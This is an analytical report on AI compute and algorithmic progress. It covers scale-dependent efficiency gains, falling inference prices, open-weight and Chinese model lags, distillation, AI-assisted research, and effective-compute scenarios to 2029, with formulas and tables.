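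The new account's total of 3,360 is still 6.5 times smaller than the old estimate of 22,000. Better data and better ways of splitting text into pieces could explain some of the gap, but the researchers tested neither.

### Progress relative to what?

If gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which method researchers use as the baseline. Suppose a developer adopts the new method in the invented example and then increases its training runs from 10^20 to 10^24 FLOP over eight years. Its efficiency relative to the old method rises tenfold, or 33 per cent a year, although nobody has invented anything in that time, while its efficiency relative to the new method stays the same.

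Gundlach and colleagues show the same effect with their own results. They consider a series of ever-larger modern transformers with a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text. The efficiency of these models grows by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs but stays at a constant factor of 2 relative to ordinary transformers.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates how much training efficiency improves when compute is held fixed. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold along the path of growing training runs, but only 155-fold at a constant 10^18 FLOP. It doubled about every 7 months by the first measure and every 13 months by the second. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to transformers.

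A developer with little compute should also gain less from the same idea. In the invented example, a university group training with 10^20 FLOP gets a gain of 3, while a company with 10^24 gets 30. The disadvantage is modest when the difference in compute is smaller. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million for Meta's largest Llama 3.1, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. With this 11-fold difference in compute, the transformer's advantage over an LSTM would be about 2.5 times smaller for DeepSeek than for Meta, but still in the thousands. DeepSeek's most useful innovations, which included a mixture of experts, also work best at scale. DeepSeek could use them despite having less compute than the leaders because its training run was still enormous by academic standards.

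Some methods may even favour small developers. Forethought cites a study in which filtering training data helped at low compute but hurt at high compute.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, accepts that scale dependence explains part of the gain his team measured. His main objection, in Epoch AI's review of the evidence, is that the experiments stop at 10^18 FLOP, and below 10^17 for LSTMs, while the conclusions extend to 10^23, and the slopes might change in between. He also thinks better data explains much of the recent progress, since models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute.

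The extrapolation is fragile. If the difference between the two slopes were a quarter smaller or larger, with performance at 10^16 FLOP unchanged, the total gain would fall to 485-fold or rise to 35,860-fold. An error of that size is possible because few researchers have tried to scale up LSTMs. Turning off dropout, a standard setting, improved the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9, so further tuning might narrow the gap. Even so, scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain across the whole range of estimates.

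The estimated share of gains that depend on scale could also be too low. Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that found a twentyfold gain at 10^20. Both studies found that the gain grows with compute, though they disagree about its size.

Cunningham and colleagues consider the case for scale dependence conclusive but question what it means for the future. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected training runs to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work at a fixed scale, and past experience would be a poor guide to how many such methods exist.

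### Whether finding better algorithms needs compute

Researchers also need compute to test ideas, and small tests are less reliable when gains depend on scale. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

Economists describe how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the price of compute falls by 1 per cent relative to wages, companies use σ per cent more compute per researcher. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model research effort as:

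effort = (γ × K^r + (1 − γ) × L^r)^(1 ÷ r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

K is research compute, L is the number of researchers and γ is the weight on compute. The table shows what happens when the number of researchers grows while compute stays fixed. Both inputs start at 1, and γ is 0.5.

| Researchers | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 30 |

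When σ is below 1, effort has a ceiling, here at 2, no matter how many researchers a company adds. The same limit would apply if AI systems did the researchers' work.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the wages, headcount and computing costs of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They got 2.58 when they measured compute in FLOP, which makes compute and researchers good substitutes, and −0.10 when they measured it in experiments the size of a leading model's training run. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

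The results differ because compute became cheaper while experiments became more expensive. If the price of a FLOP falls to a tenth while the largest training run grows 100-fold, a full-scale experiment costs ten times as much. Over the same period, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. If the relevant input is FLOP, they were shifting their spending toward an input that was getting cheaper, as buyers do with substitutes. If it is large experiments, they were spending a larger share on an input whose price was rising faster than wages, which suggests that they could not do without it.

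The data do not show which description is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption makes the number of full-scale experiments the same every year, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also uncertain, because a different method of calculating the price of compute lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1.

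Both descriptions are probably partly right, since researchers can learn a lot from small experiments but have to confirm some results at scale. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive and suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

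### AI systems as researchers

AI systems can add research labour much faster than companies can hire people, but running them takes compute too. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI would have to help for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which builds on the Rosetta Stone formula. Their condition is:

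return to research × extra research effort per index point × 6.5 > 1

Models gain 6.5 points when effective compute rises by a factor of e, about 2.7. The return to research compares growth in algorithmic efficiency with growth in research effort. The researchers assume that both triple each year, so the return is 1, and each point has to raise research effort by at least 15 per cent (1 ÷ 6.5). Anthropic's engineers reported working four times as fast with a model about 16 points above the one available in early 2025. That is 9 per cent a point (4^(1 ÷ 16) ≈ 1.09), and the researchers think even this is probably an overestimate.

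The threshold depends heavily on how much progress comes from research. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, the return is 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 per cent, below the engineers' figure. If instead half the measured logarithmic gain comes from larger training runs, a return of 1 falls to 0.5 and the threshold rises to 31 per cent.

Direct evidence from the companies is mixed. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervised this work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Anthropic's earlier report *When AI builds itself* compared the research decisions of Claude models with those of human researchers. The Claude models of 2025 made the better choice about half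 the time, and a newer one did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

A larger share of the work does not mean an equal gain in speed. Anthropic's August risk report described its research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, helps to explain this:

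overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of a project's time that a task used to take, and s is how many times faster the task has become. If coding took half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project goes only 1.8 times faster. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. Waiting for experiments to finish would also limit the speedup.

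*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model of that name, reported no significant speed-up in Google DeepMind's own progress in October. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The model did score above the trend, which Google put down to more compute and organisational investment.

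In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) notes that he did not claim the process runs on its own. His evidence included a faster release schedule, with four Gemini 4 models in five weeks, but release frequency is a poor measure of how efficiently a company trains each model. His account and the October report could both be right, because help from AI may be keeping progress steady as improvements become harder to find.

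## Cheaper inference, smaller models and who benefits

In recent years, the price of achieving a given test score with an AI model has fallen by a factor of roughly 5 to 13 a year. Better algorithms probably account for a factor of about 3, with cheaper hardware and stronger competition accounting for the rest. The best models have still become more expensive to run because they do longer work on each task. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, match most capabilities of the leading closed models three to seven months later.

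### How each method saves compute

Models read and write text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one. For each token, a model performs about two operations for every parameter it uses:

FLOP per answer ≈ 2 × parameters used × tokens

Some methods reduce the parameters or the tokens, and others leave the chips idle for less of the time.

A developer can train a smaller model on more text, which may take more compute at first but reduces the compute needed for every later answer. Suppose that a model with 50 billion parameters, trained on 6 trillion tokens, does as well as one with 100 billion trained on 2 trillion. Training the smaller one takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 1.2 × 10^24, but it then uses 10^11 fewer operations for each token it processes for users. The developer recovers the extra training compute after 6 trillion tokens. Fireworks, a company that hosts open-weight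 models, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that models below a certain size probably cannot have strong general abilities as agents, however well developers train them.

DeepSeek's V3, a mixture-of-experts model, uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token, about 18 times fewer than a "dense" model of the same size, which uses all of them. The real saving is smaller, because a dense model could do as well with fewer parameters. The chips also have to hold every expert, or sub-network, in memory and pass tokens between them. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found in *The Price of Progress* (2025) that dense models were still the cheapest choice where low accuracy was enough, perhaps because experts below a certain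 size are not useful.

Lower-precision arithmetic stores each parameter in fewer bits. At 16 bits, V3's parameters would take up 1,342 gigabytes, slightly more than two eight-chip H100 servers can hold. At 4 bits, they would take up 336 gigabytes and fit in one server, and the chips could read them four times as fast. Rounding the parameters loses some accuracy, and developers who have already gone from 16 bits to 4 can't reduce precision much further.

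Batching, or serving many users at once, uses arithmetic units that would otherwise sit idle. An H100 can perform roughly 590 operations for each byte it reads, but with 8-bit parameters a single user needs only two. In theory, the chip could therefore serve almost 300 users in the time it takes to serve one. In practice, the records of their conversations usually limit the batch to fewer users. Large batches also make each user wait longer.

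Caching means a model doesn't have to process the same text twice. If a new request begins with text that the model has already processed, the provider can reuse the stored records and charge about a tenth of the normal price. Suppose an agent works in 40 steps and sends the same 50,000 tokens each time, at $1 per million. Without caching, those tokens cost $2. Caching reduces the total to about 25 cents, with 5 cents for the first step and half a cent for each of the others. The saving disappears if the beginning of the text changes, and caching doesn't lower the price of the text the model writes.

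In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model keeps the draft up to the first mistake and adds one token of its own. If the draft has four tokens and each is right 80 per cent of the time, a pass produces 3.4 tokens on average instead of one, but this falls to 1.6 if each is right only 40 per cent of the time. Checking uses arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle, so the method helps less when a large batch already keeps them busy. Multiplying the best result for each method would therefore overstate the total saving.

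Distillation also makes answers cheaper, because it trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. DistilBERT, for example, has 40 per cent fewer parameters than BERT. But heavily distilled models seem more brittle, and Epoch AI suspects that they do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use.

Developers also train models to reason more briefly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini generated about 43 million tokens to score about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 reached a similar score with about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold.

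### How fast prices have fallen

In 2025 Epoch AI chose milestones on six benchmarks and tracked the cheapest model that reached each one. The price per token fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the milestone. For matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the price fell 40-fold a year.

The fastest price declines were measured over short periods. Matching GPT-4o's score on the same questions cost $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024 and 12 cents in December. Prices would fall more than 1,000-fold in a year if this 62-fold drop in seven months continued at the same rate, but nobody has seen such a rapid decline last that long. Epoch AI has since called its 2025 results less than ideal evidence, partly because they don't account for how many tokens a model needs and partly because developers may have trained for the benchmarks.

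Its 2026 update, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), measures the cost of the whole answer. It reports that the cost of reaching a given score fell 13-fold a year across five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. The cost fell fastest for new capabilities, by 75-fold a year just after a model first reached a score and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new capability until rivals match it.

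Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, adjusted list prices per token for capability across 500 models and found a much slower fall of about 40 per cent a year, or 1.7-fold. Prices did not fall between January and July 2026. Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale, while the other studies follow the cheapest model at each capability level. A customer who always switches to the cheapest model at a given level therefore saves far more than one who picks a typical model.

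| Source | What it follows | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Lowest price per token at a fixed score | To early 2025 | 9 to 900 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark at a fixed score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 times |
| Roodman and Bye | Lowest cost of reaching a fixed score | 2023 to 2026 | 13 times |
| Zhu | List price per token, adjusted for capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 times |

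### Why a price is a poor measure of compute

A provider can cut a price without saving any compute, because hardware gets cheaper and profit margins shrink:

fall in price = saving in compute × fall in hardware cost × fall in margins

To separate these, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models. Any company can host them, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. If prices across all models fall faster than prices for open-weight models, the difference is probably due to shrinking margins.

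| Yearly factor | Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Competition mathematics (AIME) |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Thinner margins | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Total fall in price | 5.3 | 11.7 |

The mathematics price fell twice as fast as the science price, but the estimated gain from algorithms was almost the same. The first figure for algorithms has a 90 per cent range of 1.5 to 6.8. That figure hardly changes if the calculation uses the faster rate of hardware improvement in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), 49 per cent a year.

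Tadepalli notes that the gain is close in size to the one for pre-training. Multiplying the two gains would count some progress twice, because a method that gives a smaller model the same ability makes it cheaper both to train and to use.

Subsidies can distort prices even more. *Prices Tumble* reports that Baidu made two of its models free after DeepSeek cut the price of its V2 model to 14 cents per million input tokens in 2024. Baidu's models still took compute to run. Scarcity pushes prices up, so the rise in chip rents in early 2026 may have hidden some efficiency gains. Zhu's index stopped falling in the same months, although nobody has shown that the rents were the cause.

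### Longer answers and agent runs

On the benchmarks Gundlach and colleagues studied, the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Reasoning models and agents use far more tokens per task than earlier models. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved only about half as fast once Gundlach's team held spending constant.

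In this invented example, the price per token falls tenfold while a new model uses twenty times as many tokens.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per task | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $1 |
| Cost per task | 5 cents | 10 cents |

The cost per task doubles. If the price reflects compute, the compute per task also doubles, and a company that keeps running the same number of tasks needs twice as many chips. A customer who is satisfied with the old quality, and can get it in 5,000 tokens, now pays half a cent.

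The philosopher Toby Ord argues that this burden will persist because reinforcement learning improves models mainly by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs, which users pay for every time. Epoch AI replies that the cost of any particular task falls quickly. If it falls tenfold each year, a job that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it will cost $500 two years later. Both can be right, because users who move on to harder tasks as older ones become cheap will keep paying high prices.

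### Whether cheaper use raises total demand

When the compute needed per task falls tenfold, total compute use rises only if people run more than ten times as many tasks. Economists call such a rise the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) asserts that this already happens in AI, with each tenfold fall in cost expanding the market more than tenfold.

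Use is growing fast. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, has recently been doubling about every month. But these researchers work for the company that owns the models, so their use is weak evidence of how customers respond to prices. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use of AI among the public has more than doubled. Doubling the number of users would not by itself offset even a threefold efficiency gain, so the amount of work per user matters more.

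Chip rents are better evidence about total demand. Rents for old chips rose in early 2026, even as chipmakers added new capacity at a record pace. They would have fallen if efficiency gains were leaving chips idle, so total demand must have grown faster than efficiency and supply together. It is harder to say how much of this growth came from lower prices, because models also became much more capable, and people would have used them more even at the old price.

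AI use could grow much more if people can find enough work for agents. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models.

### Who gains from efficiency

Better algorithms affect competition in two ways. Suppose a capability takes 10^26 FLOP to train and only the leading developer has that much compute. If algorithms become ten times as efficient, a rival with 10^25 FLOP can reach the same capability. This is the access effect. The leader still has ten times the rival's compute, so it can use the same algorithms to train a model that would previously have taken 10^27 FLOP. This is the performance effect.

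When Gundlach and colleagues compared models' scores and costs on GPQA Diamond in late 2025, open-weight models offered the best value at low and medium cost, while closed models had the highest scores. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

The business school IMD argues that once an open-weight model can do a job, no company can charge much more for that job than the cost of running the model. This helps customers and puts pressure on the profits of OpenAI and Anthropic. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks the threat to these companies is smaller than it looks, because closed models are also getting cheaper at each level of performance. Lower prices protect the companies' sales for ordinary work only if they can match the prices of open models, but they face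 less competition for work that needs the most capable models.

If everyone has equally good algorithms, a simple formula shows how far behind a developer with less compute should be:

lag in years = ln(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ ln(a × c)

Here a is the yearly gain in training efficiency and c is the yearly growth in the leader's training compute, which Epoch AI estimates is 5-fold. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about 10 months behind if training efficiency improves 3-fold a year, and about 7 months behind if it improves 10-fold. Faster algorithmic progress therefore shortens the lag, but it doesn't close the gap in compute.

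### DeepSeek and its successors

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, at roughly a tenth of the usual price for a model of its class. Cloutier and colleagues say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but they think two Chinese models from mid-2026, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that produce most of Anthropic's growth. Chinese developers now lead in open weights. Nine of the ten main open-weight releases between January 2025 and August 2026 in the timeline in Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) are Chinese.

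In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each open-weight model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first scored as well to the day the open model's weights became public.

| Open-weight model | Released | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days |
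| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon's Ergo | December 2026 | 175 days |

The lag grows every day until a better open model appears. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, it had grown from 64 days to 93 by 3 December. By these figures, the lag has not narrowed steadily since 2024, when Llama was 71 days behind.

Other measures mostly give longer lags. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind since January 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports the same figure from Mozilla. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models of all kinds have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14. In cybersecurity, the open-weight lag is six to seven months. All these comparisons use released models, so the true gap is wider if the leading companies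 have better unreleased ones.

The average lag of seven months is about what the formula predicts for a tenfold difference in compute. A lag of four months would imply a difference of only 2.5- to 3.7-fold, which seems small when the United States has about seven times as much computing capacity as China. Open-weight developers may be concentrating their chips on fewer models, or they may be learning directly from the leaders' models. Benchmarks may also overstate how good their models are.

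### How much distillation explains

American companies accuse Chinese rivals of distilling their models without permission. Distillation, or training on a closed model's replies, saves a developer much of the cost of finding good examples and methods. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that distillation plausibly has a significant influence on Chinese capabilities and is relatively easy to restrict. They also list other American contributions, including smuggled chips, purchased training environments and research help from American models.

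American and Chinese developers borrow from each other. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. Chinese developers have also produced methods of their own that distillation cannot explain, such as DeepSeek's work on mixtures of experts.

A developer that relied on distillation would find it hard to overtake the model it copied. Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American, which is consistent with distillation holding other developers back, but a shortage of chips would explain it equally well. Distilled models should also do worse on unfamiliar work than on well-known benchmarks. The longer lag in cybersecurity is weak evidence of this, because developers may have put less effort into that field. Amazon's Ergo was almost three times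 as far behind at release as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, even though Amazon has far more chips. Compute alone therefore does not determine the lag, but the comparison does not show whether distillation or skill explains the difference.

Distillation probably explains part of the short lag, but there is no reliable estimate of how much. A better test would be whether the lag grows after American companies make their models harder to copy. The result would be hard to interpret now, because the United States restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips in November 2026, which should also increase the lag.

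## Combining hardware and algorithms into effective compute

The effective compute of the world's AI chips has probably grown by a factor of 6 to 25 a year since 2024. For the largest training runs, the trend implies a factor of 11 to 45, because developers have enlarged these runs faster than the stock has grown. Both ranges are broad mainly because estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely.

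### One product for the stock, another for training runs

The table multiplies growth in physical compute by growth in algorithmic efficiency. It uses efficiency gains of 2.5, 5 and 10 times a year: the low end of the plausible range, the geometric mean of the two ends, and the high end. Doubling times are in brackets.

| | Physical growth per year | Efficiency grows 2.5 times | Efficiency grows 5 times | Efficiency grows 10 times |
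|---|---|---|---|---|
| World stock | 2.5 times | 6 times (4.5 months) | 12.5 times (3.3 months) | 25 times (2.6 months) |
| Largest training runs | 4.5 times | 11 times (3.4 months) | 22.5 times (2.7 months) | 45 times (2.2 months) |

The lower half of the range is more likely for the world stock, because much of the stock is used to run finished models, and algorithms seem to have made that only about three times more efficient each year. Applying the training rate to the whole stock would overstate its effective growth almost sixfold over three years (1.8³ ≈ 5.8).

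Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent range of 4 to 6. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the performance of the leading systems grew more slowly, by 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and early 2025, with the number of chips and the speed of each chip both growing 1.6-fold a year. The remaining factor of about 1.8 has to come from longer runs, better utilisation, lower-precision arithmetic or giving one run a larger share of the available chips, none of which can continue indefinitely.

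The world's supply of chips does not yet limit training runs. The largest publicly known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about 0.3 per cent of what 16 million H100s could do in a year of 16-bit arithmetic at 30 per cent utilisation. If that share grew 1.8-fold a year, a single run would not need the whole stock for almost 10 years, and cost and time will stop that growth much sooner.

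Benchmark scores provide a rough check on the figures for training runs. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, the best models improve by 0.55 units a year. If capability rises by k units for each e-fold increase in compute, effective compute grows by a factor of e^(0.55 ÷ k) a year. Their average k of 0.168 gives 26-fold growth, and their other values give between 12-fold and 98-fold. This method doesn't require dividing progress between compute and algorithms, but it is too sensitive to k to narrow the range.

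### Where simple multiplication goes wrong

The formula treats the two growth rates as independent, but some algorithms save more compute in larger runs. If the gain rises with compute to the power 0.39, as in the comparison of transformers with LSTMs by Gundlach and colleagues, then 4.5-fold annual growth in training runs alone raises measured efficiency 1.8-fold a year. If measured efficiency grows 5-fold a year, new ideas account for only a factor of 2.8. If growth in training runs then slowed to 1.3-fold a year and new ideas kept contributing at the same rate, efficiency would grow 3.1-fold a year and effective compute 4-fold, whereas simple multiplication would predict 6.5-fold. The correction would be smaller for a baseline more modern than an LSTM.

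Multiplying growth in the hardware stock by a fall in price can count the same gain twice. The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year, and multiplying that by the stock's 2.5-fold growth gives 32.5-fold growth in effective compute. But the fall in cost partly reflects thinner profit margins and cheaper hardware, and cheaper hardware has already helped buyers to enlarge the stock. Using only the estimated gain from algorithms, about 3.2-fold, gives 8-fold growth. Lower precision can cause the same error. If a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic doubles a chip's operations per second, the doubling should be counted only once, as either a hardware gain or an algorithmic one.

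Applying one efficiency rate to every task causes a different error. A method that halves the tokens a coding agent needs does nothing for a system that selects advertisements. If half the stock runs language models whose efficiency grows 5-fold, and the software on the other half improves 1.5-fold, the average gain is 3.25-fold. Using a single growth rate for hardware causes the same problem, since capacity for long agent sessions grew 4.6-fold in the same year that 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold.

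Even among language models, a single number can't capture all the differences in capability. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher on a coding benchmark, and lower on one that involved images, than their overall capability predicted. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, calls the idea of training compute as a single number that determines capability "increasingly fraught", although the group's own model relies on it.

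Old chips also don't benefit from better algorithms immediately. To use a better training method, a developer usually has to train a new model, and customers then have to switch to it. When the AI Futures Project added the training step to its forecasting model, the forecast acceleration became slower.

### Three scenarios to the end of 2029

The scenarios start with 50 million H100e at the end of 2026, including 30 million added that year, and do not subtract retired chips. If the recent trend continues, both the stock and yearly additions grow 2.5-fold a year.

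- **Spending stalls.** Buyers spend the same amount each year, and chips improve by 30 per cent a year.
- **Memory stays scarce.** The supply of memory for AI chips grows by 50 per cent a year, and each H100e needs as much memory as before. Additions therefore also grow by 50 per cent a year.
- **Controls bind fully.** China can no longer import, smuggle or rent foreign chips. It starts with 3.5 million H100e and adds only its own production, which was about 1.1 million in 2026 and grows by 30 per cent a year. Other buyers take the chips that China would have received.

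| Stock at the end of the year (million H100e) | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, recent trend | 50 | 125 | 313 | 781 |
| World, spending stalls | 50 | 89 | 140 | 206 |
| World, memory stays scarce | 50 | 95 | 163 | 264 |
| World, controls bind fully | 50 | 125 | 313 | 781 |
| China, 5 per cent of additions on the recent trend | 3.5 | 7.3 | 16.6 | 40.1 |
| China, controls bind fully | 3.5 | 4.9 | 6.8 | 9.2 |

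A spending stall reduces the world's computing stock the most, leaving it 29 per cent below trend after one year, 55 per cent below after two and 74 per cent below after three. A memory shortage is nearly as harmful but less likely to last that long, because new memory plants should open in late 2027 and 2028. Fully binding export controls would cut world capacity in 2029 by only 4 per cent, even if factories did not make the chips that China would have bought, but they would cut China's capacity by 77 per cent.

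The losses look smaller when measured as delays. If efficiency grows 5-fold a year, a stall leaves effective compute at the end of 2029 a factor of about 3.8 below the trend, which is a delay of only six months. China's effective compute would grow roughly 330-fold over the three years even under fully binding controls.

These figures assume that algorithms keep improving at the same rate when hardware slows. A hardware stall might also slow algorithmic progress, perhaps because researchers could run fewer large experiments. If it reduced the yearly efficiency gain from 5-fold to 4-fold, effective compute in 2029 would be about half what it would be with the hardware stall alone, and the delay would exceed nine months. The rate of algorithmic progress is also uncertain. If efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year instead of 5-fold, effective compute in 2029 will be one-eighth as large, a greater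 loss than in any of the hardware scenarios.

An International Energy Agency projection suggests that extrapolating the recent hardware trend is optimistic. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that electricity use by AI-focused data centres will triple between 2025 and 2030, growing by about 25 per cent a year. If computing per watt improves 1.34-fold a year, as Pilz and colleagues found at leading sites, capacity would grow about 1.7-fold a year. This is between the average growth rates in the stall scenario (1.6-fold) and the memory scenario (1.74-fold).

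### How long a smaller country takes to catch up with today's leader

By Epoch AI's estimate, the United States has 72 per cent of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 and China has 10 per cent. China therefore needs 7.2 times its present effective compute to match what the United States has now. The wait is:

years = ln(larger stock ÷ smaller stock) ÷ ln(a × k)

Here a is the yearly growth in efficiency, which both countries share, and k is the yearly growth in the smaller country's stock. The table compares growth at the world rate with 1.75-fold growth, about what China probably achieved in 2026.

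| Yearly efficiency gain | Wait if China's stock grows 2.5 times a year | Wait if it grows 1.75 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 months | 42 months |
| 2.5 times | 13 months | 16 months |
| 5 times | 9 months | 11 months |
| 10 times | 7 months | 8 months |

Efficiency gains shared by both countries greatly shorten the time China needs to reach today's American level of effective compute, but they do not change the ratio between the two countries because they multiply both stocks equally. If both stocks grow 2.5-fold a year, the United States will still have 7.2 times as much effective compute as China when China reaches that level. If China's stock grows only 1.75-fold a year while the American stock grows 2.5-fold, the American lead widens to 21-fold after three years.

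Keeping algorithms secret widens the gap in effective compute. If algorithmic efficiency grows 5-fold a year and China gets each improvement six months late, the gap rises from 7.2-fold to 16-fold. If hardware also grows 2.5-fold a year, the time China needs to reach the leader's current level rises from 9 months to 13.

The wait depends only weakly on how accurately analysts measure the two stocks. Pilz and colleagues put the American share of supercomputer performance at 75 per cent and the Chinese share at 15, a 5-fold gap. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI, puts China's share at about 5 per cent in H100e and 11.5 per cent by electric power. The H100e share is lower because Chinese chips are less efficient. Using 5 per cent for China and 72 for the United States makes the gap 14.4-fold. At the middle efficiency rate, the wait is about 8 months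 for the 5-fold gap and about 13 months for the 14.4-fold gap.

The calculation also treats a country's chips as one pool, although companies divide them among many projects and Chinese companies use some chips abroad. This makes it more useful for estimating a country's total capacity for AI work than for predicting when its best model will match an American one.

### Models with feedback

*GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, lets hardware and software respond to investment instead of fixing their growth rates in advance. Its main equation, in simplified form, is:

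yearly change in C = C × growth rate of S − 0.3 × C + I × H × S

Effective compute is the stock of computing capacity multiplied by software efficiency. Investment in chips, multiplied by the computing capacity that a dollar buys, gives the capacity added to the stock. Better software therefore improves the whole stock, whereas better hardware improves only new purchases. Suppose software efficiency is 1 and a stock of 100 units loses 30 in a year and gains 150, leaving 220. Doubling software efficiency would raise effective compute from 220 to 440. Doubling the capacity each dollar buys would instead raise purchases from 150 to 300, giving 370.

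The loss of 30 per cent a year includes both physical wear and obsolescence, and is much higher than the recent rate of retirement. If additions grow 2.5-fold a year, a loss at this rate makes the stock about a sixth smaller than the total ever sold.

GATE also makes rapid expansion more expensive. In a simple version of its cost formula, with a quadratic cost curve and the scale parameter set to 1, growing the stock by half in a year adds 25 per cent to the chips' basic price, and growing it to 2.5 times its size adds 75 per cent. The model normally uses a steeper curve to reflect the time needed to build chip factories and obtain specialised equipment.

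Software efficiency depends on research spending, R:

growth rate of S = θ × S^−φ × R^λ

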